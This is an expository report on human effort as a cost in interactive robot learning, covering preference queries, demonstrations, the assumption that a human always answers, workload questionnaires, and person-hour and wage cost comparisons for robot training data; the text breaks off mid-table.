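# Human effort as a cost in interactive robot learning

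## How a robot learns from a person's feedback

In interactive robot learning, a robot improves at a task by interacting with a person. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, requires that the robot improve because of the interaction and that the robot and the person each influence what the other does. This excludes a robot that engineers train once on old recordings.

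An engineer can program a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee to a table without hitting anything. But the engineer can't know how the person sitting there with a laptop would like the arm to move: how low over the table, how far from the laptop, and whether a steadier ride is worth a longer wait. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) use a version of this example in *Physical Interaction as Communication* and point out that such preferences differ between people and can change from day to day. The robot has to learn them from the person, and the methods for doing so require the person to do very different things.

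### Five kinds of input

In a demonstration, the person performs the task for the robot by guiding its arm, by remote control or on video. When the person guides or steers the arm, the robot receives a whole trajectory, the sequence of positions and movements from start to finish. This large amount of data includes aspects of the motion that the person was not thinking about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone showing an arm how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. Nobody can tell from the recordings alone whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or had too much to attend to.

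A preference query requires much less from the person, who only picks the better of two motions the robot shows. This choice carries at most one bit of information (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*). But the query can address a single unresolved question about what the person wants, such as whether they would accept a longer path to keep coffee away from the laptop, and they need no skill at steering a robot arm to answer it.

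A person can correct a robot in the middle of a motion, for example by pushing its arm down when it is carrying a cup too high. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm yields but goes back to its old path once the person lets go, and the person has to push again. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence about what the person wants, and their robot changes the rest of the motion accordingly. Pushes are imprecise, and someone pressing a seven-jointed arm down may accidentally tilt the cup too, so the team also tested a rule that updates only the one aspect of the task that best matches the push.

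In an intervention, a supervisor temporarily takes control of the robot. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studies a similar kind of feedback called "corrections", in which the person pauses the robot and supplies a new path. The robot receives its planned motion, the moment at which the person stepped in, and the person's replacement motion. In 876 such episodes from 120 people, Wang found that comparing the new path with the planned one was particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while the robot's behaviour leading up to the intervention was a strong basis for forecasting corrections.

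In a help request, the robot asks a person for information or for an action it cannot manage alone. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it encounters an unfamiliar tool. Merker and colleagues built a robot that looks for the features that vary most suspiciously across its existing demonstrations, produces a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. Sometimes the person does the job and the robot learns nothing. One of the planners in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) chooses among asking for a preference, asking for a skill demonstration, and assigning the task to the robot or the human, each of which has a cost.

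Names for these types vary across the literature, and the types overlap, since a help request often ends in a demonstration. Baraka and colleagues also count evaluation (a thumbs-up or a score after the fact) as a separate type. Researchers have mostly studied each type separately. In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first algorithm to choose between types of interaction by comparing how much information each would provide.

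### Reward weights and noisy choices

To learn from any of this, the robot needs a description of "what the person wants" that a computer can adjust. The usual one is a weighted sum. Engineers pick some features of a motion, such as how level the cup stays and how much room it leaves around the laptop. Each feature gets a total over the whole trajectory ξ, and the list of totals is Φ(ξ). The reward weights ω are the numbers that say how much the person cares about each feature. The reward of a motion is then

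R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ),

which means: multiply each total by its weight and add up. The robot can compute Φ for any motion it might make. Only ω is unknown, and learning what the person wants comes down to estimating a handful of numbers.

An invented example has two motions and two people. Person A cares only about a level cup and has weights (1, 0). Person B cares about both features, but somewhat more about the laptop, and has weights (0.6, 0.8).

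| Motion | Levelness | Clearance from laptop | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, ξ₁ | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Detour, ξ₂ | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

A should pick the direct path and B the detour. But people misjudge, get distracted and press the wrong button, so most methods do not treat an answer as proof. They use a noisy choice model, in which a person usually picks the better option and errs more often when the options are close:

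P(choose ξ₁) = exp R(ξ₁) / (exp R(ξ₁) + exp R(ξ₂)).

The probability of choosing A is exp 3 / (exp 3 + exp 2), or 20.1 / 27.5, which is about 0.73. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so any pair that differs by 1 gives the same probability. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and a difference of 0.1 gives 0.52, which is close to chance.

The same idea applies to demonstrations, except that the person chooses among all possible motions instead of two options, and a coefficient β represents how carefully they perform. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. The likelihood of a demonstration depends on a feature's β and weight only through their product. In the laptop problem, a product near zero could mean that the person does not care about the laptop (weight near zero) or was not paying attention to it (β near zero), and more demonstrations like it cannot distinguish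 the two.

Wang uses an alternative to these formulas, learning a nonlinear value function and modeling the noise with a normal curve. More important for this report, the standard formula has no term for the person's exhaustion, because the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap in reward. Bıyık and colleagues assume that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's weights, so the fortieth answer of an afternoon counts as much as the first. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) does include exhaustion in its formal description of feedback.

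### The active learning loop

A robot that chooses its own questions holds a belief, which is a probability for every candidate set of weights. It chooses a question, receives the answer, updates the belief, and repeats. It updates the belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each candidate by the probability that a person with those weights would have given this answer, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

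Suppose the robot has narrowed the possibilities to A's weights and B's weights and gives each a probability of 0.5. It shows the direct path and the detour, and the person picks the detour. Someone with A's weights would make that choice with probability 0.27, and someone with B's weights would make it with probability 0.73. The robot multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the choice, which gives 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135 for A and 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365 for B. It then divides each product by their sum, 0.5, to get its new belief of 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B.

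That is a fairly weak conclusion, so the robot asks again, offering two motions, one of which scores 2 points higher on levelness and 1 point lower on clearance. The difference in reward is 2 under A but only 0.4 under B, so the person would pick the more level motion with probability 0.88 under A and 0.60 under B. If the person picks the motion with more clearance, the belief in B rises to 0.90. If the person picks the more level one, the belief in B falls to 0.65. Answers can shift the belief in opposite directions, and the robot may need many of them.

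Real systems have a continuum of candidate weights and represent the belief by a set of random samples from it. The version by Bıyık and colleagues starts with one or more demonstrations, which give a rough first belief. It then asks preference queries, choosing each one to maximize the expected reduction in uncertainty minus the cost of the query. It stops when no query is worth its cost, but it has no step for handling a query that nobody answers.

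### Four costs, and a questionnaire

In each round of feedback, the person spends time watching two motions, deciding between them, and waiting for the next pair. That time also costs money if the person is paid, whether as an operator on wages or as an online worker paid by the task. Guiding and pushing the robot's arm takes physical effort. The job also imposes cognitive load, which is the share of working memory it occupies, for instance when the person has to remember the first motion while watching the second.

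One way of teaching a robot can be less physically demanding than another but more mentally demanding. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, using a joystick and making hand gestures. They rated the joystick lowest for physical demand, at 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 7, but rated its mental demand at 3.86, compared with 1.71 for guiding the arm by hand. Eight people is a small group, but the pattern is plausible because a joystick user has to break one movement into separate commands for shifting and turning.

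Ratings like these usually come from some form of the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland designed for aviation and published in 1988. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) describes workload as the cost to the human operator of getting the job done, which is close to what a robot designer needs to know. After a task, the person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and a high number on the performance scale means poor performance. The person also compares all 15 pairs of scales and chooses which one in each pair contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it is chosen, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings.

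Say someone spends an hour teaching the arm and gives these ratings: mental demand 60, physical demand 20, time 30, performance 40, effort 50 and frustration 70. In the paired comparisons, they choose mental demand five times, frustration four, effort three, performance two, time one and physical demand never. Weighting the ratings by these counts gives a score of 840 / 15 = 56. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the plain average, called the raw TLX, which is 45 here. Hart looked at 29 studies that compared the two versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, which suggested to Hart that researchers can use either.

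Answering pairwise comparisons also takes effort. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) used the task-load questionnaire to measure the effort of filling it in. The full version, which includes fifteen pairwise comparisons, took a median of 156 seconds, while the short version, which omits them, took 81. Median frustration was 70 for the full version and 40 for the short one. Only seven people did the full version and ten the short one, so the sizes of these gaps are rough. Still, fifteen quick comparisons in a row seem to be enough to irritate people, and preference-based robot learning relies on similar series of comparisons.

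Hart sees no agreed TLX score at which workload becomes too high. Researchers also alter the scales freely. Vanc and colleagues, for example, used a range of 1 to 7 and left out time demand, so their scores are not directly comparable with those on a 0 to 100 scale. Hart also notes that monitoring something undemanding can produce extremely high workload through boredom, so a person who only sits beside a robot in case it goes wrong may still report a high score.

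Many papers on robot learning count a person's answers instead of measuring the effort of giving them. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons tested whether types of interaction differ in cognitive load, response time, confidence and usability. Their 144 participants answered five questions of each of four types: giving a demonstration, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two options, and marking the best part of a single example. Participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, because slower reactions to a side task indicate higher cognitive load. Marking the best part was the most demanding, while giving demonstrations and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down were the least. Although the study was not about counting, these results suggest that the same number of answers can take different amounts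 of effort. The low load for demonstrations may not apply to real robot arms, since participants gave them by flying a simulated lunar lander with a keyboard or typing a caption for a picture.

Counting inputs is harder to defend as a measure of effort when a method mixes types of input. In simulated driving with simulated users, Bıyık and colleagues found that one demonstration followed by 10 preference queries did as well as 30 queries alone, so by count the demonstration replaced 20 answers. But when the same team had 15 people steer a physical arm from a keyboard, several complained that they could hardly control it, and the group did not rate the mixed method as easier than giving five demonstrations and no answers. Some also disliked waiting about 45 seconds for the computer to work out each query. Over a session's 15 queries, that added about eleven minutes to the time spent answering.

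## Why the algorithms assume that someone will answer

The people who disliked waiting 45 seconds for each query did at least stay in their seats. The standard loop has no place for the opposite case, in which the robot asks and nobody replies. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, present a software library of the common methods and write the belief update as a formula, in which Q is the query, q the response and ω the reward weights:

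new belief(ω) ∝ P(q | Q, ω) × old belief(ω).

The algorithm has nothing to compute without q, the human's answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same loop five years later, and its q can only be A or B. The noisy choice model gives those two values probabilities that add up to 1, so it assigns no probability to the human not answering. The APReL tutorial includes the line "we will assume a real human is going to respond to the queries", which specifies that the human is real rather than simulated and presupposes that they will respond.

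Some versions allow a third reply, such as "about equal", but somebody still has to look at the two motions and give it.

Silence would not be hard to add to the model. If a person answers with probability α, whatever the question and whatever their weights, then an unanswered question carries no evidence about the weights and leaves the robot's belief unchanged. The expected information gain of every question falls from I to αI, so the best question is still the best. The robot would need more requests, though. At α = 0.4, getting ten answers takes 25 requests on average. And because silence doesn't change its belief, the robot would keep choosing the same question, even when nobody is home. A method for real homes would have to deal with that. Researchers have mostly left silence out, for reasons that each make good sense on their own.

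### What the proofs need

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the robot chooses each question greedily, looking only one answer ahead. Greedy choices could in principle turn out badly, so theorists want a guarantee that they won't. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give one in terms of "volume". Before rescaling, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by a number no greater than 1, so the total shrinks. The volume removed is the amount lost. In the laptop example of the previous section, the products 0.135 and 0.365 added up to 0.5, so that answer removed half the volume. The robot picks the pair of motions whose less useful answer removes the most volume.

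A robot that asks one question at a time in this way removes at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would remove, if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions as that strategy. For 95% of the volume, about three times as many is enough. The theorem assumes that answers follow the noisy choice model, in which every query returns one of two replies. If silence counted as a third reply that removes nothing, the volume removed in the worst case would be zero for every pair, and the rule would score good and bad pairs the same.

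A theorist could presumably allow for randomly unanswered questions by accepting a bound that is looser by a factor of about 1/α, where α is the probability of an answer. Bıyık and Sadigh's theorem already does something similar for robots that prepare b queries at a time to reduce waiting. It multiplies the number of questions by b, because the proof counts only one query per batch and treats the rest as uninformative. Assuming an answer is simpler and gives a smaller bound.

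The assumption does more work in imitation learning, where the robot copies an expert's actions. A robot that has only seen good demonstrations doesn't know how to recover from its own mistakes, so one error leads to unfamiliar situations and more errors. If it errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε, so a task twice as long can go four times as badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, dealt with this through an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

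1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first policy, meaning a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action.
2. Run the policy and record every state it visits, including the ones it reached by mistake.
3. Get the expert's action for each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes and certain other conditions hold, the bound on mistakes then grows in proportion to T. In the algorithm, the expert is a function, π*(s), with a value for every state s, which assumes that the expert is always available to answer. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes DAgger as querying "an always-available human", unlike later variants in which a watching supervisor or a risk budget determines when a person takes over.

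The expert in the original experiments was sometimes a person and sometimes a program. In a kart-racing game, a human supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 moments per lap over 20 laps. At five steering updates a second, that is a little over an hour of driving, and after 15 rounds the learner never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It supplied 5,000 data points in each of 20 rounds, which at the same rate would be five and a half hours of play. The team repeated this for many settings, which required no labeling by a person.

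If the expert in DAgger left moments unlabeled at random, the learner would just have less data. Skipping the confusing or frightening moments would be more harmful, because the learner gets into those moments by its own mistakes, and the purpose of DAgger is to get labels for them.

### An oracle in every corridor

Work on planning under uncertainty has explicitly included in its mathematics a person who is always available to answer. The usual model for such planning is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent doesn't know for certain what state it is in, like a delivery robot that has lost track of which corridor it is in. The agent keeps a probability for each state and looks for a plan that does well on average. Finding the optimal plan is generally so hard that large problems require approximations or simplifications.

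*Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) presents a drastically simplified model, the OPOMDP, in which the agent gets no observations from the world. At each step, the agent either acts or asks an oracle, which is available in any state and tells the agent exactly which state it is in for a fixed cost.

Suppose a robot is 75% sure that it is outside the right office. A correct delivery is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, so delivering now is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 on average. If asking costs 1 and the robot can then correct its position for free, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The robot should therefore ask, as it should whenever asking costs less than 5. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) attributes roughly this rule to the OPOMDP, in which the robot follows the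 best plan that involves no asking unless asking costs less than acting while uncertain.

The figure of 9 assumes that someone will certainly reply. If the corridor is empty, the robot is back to 5 and has lost some time. The assumption gave Armstrong-Crews and Veloso a problem they could solve. Because the oracle works the same way everywhere, the planner can treat gathering information separately from acting. They solved a problem with hundreds of thousands of action-states, far outperforming an earlier approximate method. Without that uniformity, the planner has to represent where people are and how likely each of them is to reply, which makes the problem larger again. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso allow the oracle to be either a human or a highly accurate sensor. The mathematics is the same in both cases, although a person in an office, unlike a sensor, does not travel with the robot.

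### Programs that stand in for people

Researchers usually test a new method on simulated people before they recruit participants, and simulated people always answer. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from a reward that it infers from comparisons between clips. They call real human input "prohibitive" for this purpose because it makes testing too slow. A real person's reward function is also unknown, so experimenters cannot directly check how well the robot has recovered it. A program that compares clips by a known formula answers immediately, and experimenters can score the robot against that formula.

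Lee and colleagues knew that perfect answers were unrealistic. Alongside the perfect oracle they defined five flawed teachers:

| Simulated teacher | What it does differently from the oracle |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Follows the noisy choice model |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal when their scores are close |
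| Skipping | Discards a pair when both clips are bad |

The skipping teacher comes closest to not answering, but it always watches the clips and skips based on their quality. No teacher in the set is ever absent. In the experiments, the two learning algorithms coped fairly well with the skipping and equal teachers and often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. That may be part of why later work has focused more on wrong answers than on missing ones.

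Newer work still assumes that someone will answer, including work that treats human attention as scarce. The method in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes the robot for each query and caps the total, but the problem statement still includes "a human oracle" that can respond when queried. In *PACT* (2026), a robot assistant can ask a simulated person about their intentions and needs. Each question uses up part of a budget, but the simulated person always answers.

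*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human with a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in images and text. The model often declined to choose between clips that looked alike. The paper criticizes the classical rules for selecting questions because they assume an oracle that always gives a usable label. *SPEAR* adds a third label for "no answer", leaves those pairs out of the training data, and predicts how likely the vision-language model is to choose for each new pair. It then multiplies the information gain by that probability. This is the αI from above, except that α now differs from pair to pair, so the ranking of questions does change. Abstaining because two clips look the same is different from being absent, but the same multiplication could account for both.

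### Sessions and scores

When researchers do use real people, they recruit them specifically to give feedback. Merker and colleagues recruited 12 participants for the *Asking Smarter Questions* study. Each participant answered 80 queries, 10 for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. The main analysis compares the learned rewards after the tenth answer, so everyone had to answer all 10. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and took over when they judged that it was failing or making no progress. Supervising was their only job during the session. These designs are sensible for testing whether a method learns from feedback, but they can't show how often people with other things to do would give it.

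The way researchers measure performance has the same effect. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh aim to learn the reward function "with as few data points as possible", and Lee and colleagues compare algorithms under different query budgets. Merker and colleagues plot reward against the number of preference queries, so their graph would look the same whether a robot's seventh answer came two seconds after the sixth or the next morning. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a somewhat richer measure, the share of a robot's steps during which a human was intervening. It counts a clarification question as one step because answering is easier than taking over, and an hour's wait for the answer would not change the count.

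For *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus for journal articles and conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on robots that learn from human feedback. They screened 199 records and included 20. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Five were larger, but their participants did not represent the people who would eventually use the robots.

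Eight of these studies reported the total number of data points, the most common measure of feedback. Two looked at whether the feedback was correct and one at its timing. Five measured cognitive load, typically with the NASA-TLX. The review lists no study that measured how many of the robot's requests went unanswered.

Twenty papers from one database is a small sample, and the reviewers acknowledge that their search terms may have missed relevant work. To be included, a study had to use real participants and measure effects on the human as well as on the robot, which excluded papers that relied entirely on simulated people. Only a quarter of the studies that met these criteria measured cognitive load, and the share among all papers on the subject is presumably lower.

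People who give no feedback can also be left out of the data altogether. In the virtual-reality experiment that accompanies the review, Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of the 48 participants for this reason. The exclusion is reasonable, since they wanted to study what feedback reveals. But for a robot maker, the most interesting result might be that one participant in twelve gave no feedback even in a session set up to collect it.

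### Where the assumption nearly holds

It is reasonable to assume an answer when people label recordings, because the robot isn't waiting, the clips won't change, and an employer can pay annotators to work through them. Bıyık and Sadigh point out that many people can answer queries in parallel when the aim is to learn the preferences of a population rather than one person. If one annotator goes home, another can take the next pair. Researchers can also reuse stored labels, which are always available. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tests its method partly on human labels that another team had provided in 2023.

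The same work offers some evidence that a scripted teacher is a tolerable substitute for a paid human when the task is labeling recorded clips. Across seven datasets, the method scored 78.6 on average with labels from a scripted teacher and 75.5 with labels from humans. However, the score on one simulated walking task dropped from 108.1 to 90.8 with human labels, and the comparison covers only the quality of labels that people did give.

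This defence can also apply to robots that learn only during a training period. In Zhao and colleagues' work, a person is available to correct a robot arm while it practises tasks such as plugging in a phone charger, but does not intervene once the robot is deployed. Someone has to be available for the training, which a company can schedule.

A more general defence follows from the arithmetic at the start of this section. If every request has the same chance of an answer, a method that needs ten answers will still need half as many requests as a method that needs twenty. Comparisons made with oracles would then identify the better method, even though they understate the work for both. This defence depends on requests being equally likely to be answered, which they usually aren't outside annotation work.

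Offices are the best-described example. Rosenthal and colleagues note that, unlike oracles, the people there can be reached only in their own offices and may be busy, available only part of the time, or wrong. A robot that ignores this may take a shorter route through a stretch of corridor where nobody is around to ask. On a factory floor, Coroiu and colleagues expect noise, lighting, time pressure and procedural rules to limit which kinds of feedback are possible. Rating the robot also competes with the worker's main job for attention.

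At home the robot often needs an answer from one particular person. Only the laptop's owner can decide how close the coffee may come to it, and an annotator can't answer for them while they are asleep or on the phone. Missing answers are also likely to follow a pattern. If people answer on quiet evenings and ignore the robot during the morning rush, it will learn what they prefer on quiet evenings, and more evening answers won't correct that.

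Rosenthal and colleagues considered it infeasible in 2011 to hire oracles for robots already deployed in large numbers. The number of people required was reason enough for them, since each additional robot would need another supervisor who was always available to answer.

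## What feedback costs in time and money

A company that keeps a supervisor available for every robot pays for the time the supervisor spends waiting as well as the time spent answering. The usual unit is the person-hour, one hour of one person's working time. Two people who spend 30 minutes at a robot use one person-hour, regardless of how many good demonstrations they produce. Most of the differences between published cost figures come from what the researchers chose to count.

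### Counting person-hours

*EgoLoAF* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearer accounts, comparing two ways of collecting demonstrations for a humanoid robot. In one, a person with an iPhone strapped to their chest did the task with their own hands, and software converted the video into robot motions. In the other, a team of two operated the robot itself by remote control. For each task, both methods had to produce the same number of video frames for training. The time counted includes setup, collection, failed attempts and resets, which return the robot and objects to their starting positions. It excludes unattended computing and later annotation and review.

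| Task | Chest video, one person | Remote control, two people | Ratio of person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue pack into a box | 30 min, 0.50 person-hours | 35 min, 1.17 person-hours | 2.33 |
| Tissue pack into a low bin | 37.5 min, 0.63 person-hours | 60 min, 2.00 person-hours | 3.20 |
| Two plush toys onto a tray | 42.5 min, 0.71 person-hours | 55 min, 1.83 person-hours | 2.59 |
| Tissue pack into a cabinet across the room | 62.5 min, 1.04 person-hours | 250 min, 8.33 person-hours | 8.00 |

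The four ratios average 4.03, the paper's headline figure. Much of this comes from staffing. On the box task, for example, remote control took only five minutes longer, and the second person accounts for most of the gap. Over all four tasks, remote control took 2.3 times as many minutes and 4.6 times as many person-hours. The cabinet task stands out because the robot walks away from its starting position, and returning it after each attempt is slow. A count of demonstrations would not include the second person's time or the time spent returning the robot.

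Reviewing recordings can matter as much as resets. Zeng and colleagues checked every recording in the dataset they released and discarded the ones that failed, but the table does not include that work. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each of 150 recordings, review would add 25 minutes to each method's time, and the ratio for the box task would fall from 2.33 to 1.73.

Equal numbers of frames don't make equally good data, either. Robots trained on the chest videos scored 73.1 out of 100 on average, against 74.4 for robots trained by remote control, but only the video-trained robots received an extra input describing where their hands were relative to the objects. When Zeng and colleagues gave the same input to the robots trained by remote control, those scored 86.3, so the fourfold saving from using video came with a score about 13 points lower.

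The cost of feedback also includes waiting time, because an employer would pay for the minutes that participants in the study by Bıyık and colleagues spent waiting for each new question.

### One minute or thirty-one

The choice of what to count matters more when a computer does most of the work. *Real2Sem2Real* (Strong, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) starts with one ordinary video of a person doing a task, such as putting a mug on a coffee machine, and a phone scan of the objects. The software tracks the objects, swaps in mugs and machines of different shapes, and generates robot demonstrations in simulation.

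A person controlling the real robot remotely needed about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resetting the scene, so 150 demonstrations took two hours of human time. The software needed about one minute of human time to produce 2,000 episodes, plus 25 minutes of preparation on a graphics processor (GPU) and about two hours of generation.

Both methods also need a 30-minute robot setup, which Strong and colleagues leave out because it is the same for both. Including it leaves the time saved at 119 minutes but changes the comparison from 120 minutes against 1 to 150 against 31, or about 5 to 1. A user also has to lay out a simulated copy of the scene, using a tape measure for the distances, and they list no separate time for this.

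How much setup time to count toward one task depends on how often the lab reuses the setup. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend spreading one-time expenses over all the robots and tasks that benefit from them. If one setup served ten tasks, each task would take 123 minutes by remote control and 4 minutes by video, a ratio of about 31 to 1. The same measurements can therefore give 5 to 1, 31 to 1 or 120 to 1, so readers need to know how much setup time was counted.

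On the coffee-machine task with one of the two robot arms, Strong and colleagues found that a generated episode taught the robot less than a remote-controlled demonstration did. They needed 1,320 generated episodes to match the best robot trained by remote control, but generating them took only about 80 minutes, at 3.6 seconds of computing each. With 2,000 generated episodes, the robot succeeded in 45 of 50 trials, compared with 31 of 50 for remote control. For this task, the method therefore saves human time even though each generated episode teaches less. It handles only rigid objects so far, so it can't yet save time on folding laundry.

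### What an hour costs

Multiplying person-hours by an hourly wage gives the labour cost. *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs* (Compton, October 2026) describes a job posting for people to operate four-legged robots on test routes through the city, with no robotics experience required. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) gives a range of $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, for people who film themselves doing housework as training data. Preference labelling needs no robot on site and can go to the same international workforce, so that range is a reasonable first guess for labellers too.

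A company that pays for every hour worked also pays for footage it can't use. The founder of one data company told Yang that only about half of the footage people submit is usable, so a rate of $20 an hour comes to about $40 per usable hour. Jacobs, in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores*, describes a Los Angeles scheme that pays about $80 for roughly two hours of usable video. That is also about $40 per usable hour, but the workers are not paid for the time they spend on unusable footage.

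The price of finished data is much higher than either figure. *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley teaching humanoids* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an operator at Encord, a San Francisco data company, who can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He empties the mug back into the pot by hand after each attempt and deletes the record when he spills. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 per hour of training data, which presumably has to cover the robot arms, the premises, the deleted attempts and a profit as well as the operator's wage.

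Each row of this budget for 150 usable demonstrations adds one item to the row above it. The 48 seconds and the 30-minute setup come from Strong and colleagues, the two-person team from Zeng and colleagues, and the $20 wage from Compton. The rejection rate (a quarter of attempts) and the review time (20 seconds per attempt) are assumptions.

| What the budget includes | Person-hours | Cost at $20 an hour |
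|---|---|---|
| 150 demonstrations at 48 seconds | 2.00 | $40 |
| 50 more attempts to replace rejected ones | 2.67 | $53 |
| A 30-minute setup | 3.17 | $63 |
| A second person throughout | 6.33 | $127 |
| Review of all 200 attempts | 7.44 | $149 |

The cost per usable demonstration rises from 27 cents to about a dollar, although the hourly wage stays the same. At $5 an hour, the full budget would be $37, less than the total in the first row at the San Francisco wage. These totals exclude the robot, payroll taxes and the task designer's salary.

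### When machine-made demonstrations become cheaper

Software that makes demonstrations has a high starting cost and a low cost per item, so the question for a buyer is how many demonstrations it takes to recover the starting cost. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, answer it for nine simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and hanging a cup by its handle. In their system, an AI agent writes a program describing the task, tests it in simulation and trains a controller, which then produces demonstrations in bulk. The human alternative was a person controlling the simulated robot with a handheld gripper. The break-even number is

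N = preparation cost / (human cost per demonstration − machine cost per demonstration).

Preparing a controller cost $6.95 on average. Including that cost, machine-made demonstrations became cheaper than human ones after 16 to 57 successful demonstrations, depending on the task, or 35 on average. These figures imply that a human demonstration cost roughly 20 cents more than a machine-made one.

These results depend on the assumed prices. Wang and colleagues valued human time at $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage, and GPU time at $0.51 an hour. The machine's cost per demonstration is so small that the break-even number is almost inversely proportional to the wage. At $20 an hour, the mean break-even number would fall from 35 to about 13.

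Counting unpriced human work would raise the break-even number. The $6.95 covers only 13.6 hours of GPU rental, not the agent's language-model calls or any time people spend filming the objects or fixing failed runs. If an engineer paid $50 an hour spent one hour per task on such work, the break-even number at the original wage would rise from 35 to somewhere between 250 and 300, which would still be a modest dataset by current standards.

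The controller takes hours to train, while a human operator can start producing demonstrations immediately. Wang and colleagues calculate that the controller catches up in total output only after 225 to 854 demonstrations. A lab that needs 100 demonstrations would therefore get them sooner from a person, although the controller would produce them for less money.

### A price on each interruption

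All of these calculations happen before or after the robot works, but a robot could also use prices while it works to decide whether its next step is worth somebody's time. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a small arm that practises moving a cube from the table to a tray and back, so that each task sets up the other. If the cube ends up out of reach, the robot asks for help and a person moves it. They count each time this happens as a human intervention, although the person doesn't take control of the arm.

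For every attempt, the robot records a cost vector,

c = (t, d, h),

where t is the time on the clock in seconds, d is the total movement of the joints in degrees (a stand-in for wear on the motors), and h is the number of human interventions. Three weights turn these into a single cost, λ_t·t + λ_d·d + λ_h·h. A scheduler, the program that decides what to do next, tries to maximise the total of

G − (λ_t·t + λ_d·d + λ_h·h)

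over all attempts. G is how much the robot's skill improved. The arm's skills were frozen during these experiments, so G was simply 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose the owner ignores wear and considers one success worth 50 seconds of robot time, which makes λ_t 0.02. A success that takes 24 seconds then scores 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. A failure that runs to the 48-second limit scores −0.96. If a person had to step in, the score falls by a further λ_h.

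One weakness is that h is a count. Putting a cube back took 8.8 seconds when the robot requested it, while one repair took 130 seconds, and both add 1 to h. When Telrandhe and Sharma tested a pricing rule on their recorded data, they used the duration of the help instead. In that version, λ_h is the number of seconds of robot time that one second of a person's time is worth. After a failure, the robot asks for help only if

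50 × (p_fresh − p_now) > 8.8 × λ_h.

Here p_now is the chance that an immediate retry succeeds, p_fresh is the chance of success after a person resets the scene, and 50 is the average robot time per success, in seconds. At λ_h = 1, help has to raise the chance of success by just over 0.17 to be worth requesting.

In a hypothetical example, a robot has a 0.40 chance of succeeding on a retry and a 0.65 chance after a person helps with a reset. The help raises the chance by 0.25, which is worth 12.5 seconds of robot time.

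| λ_h | Price of an 8.8-second reset, in robot seconds | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
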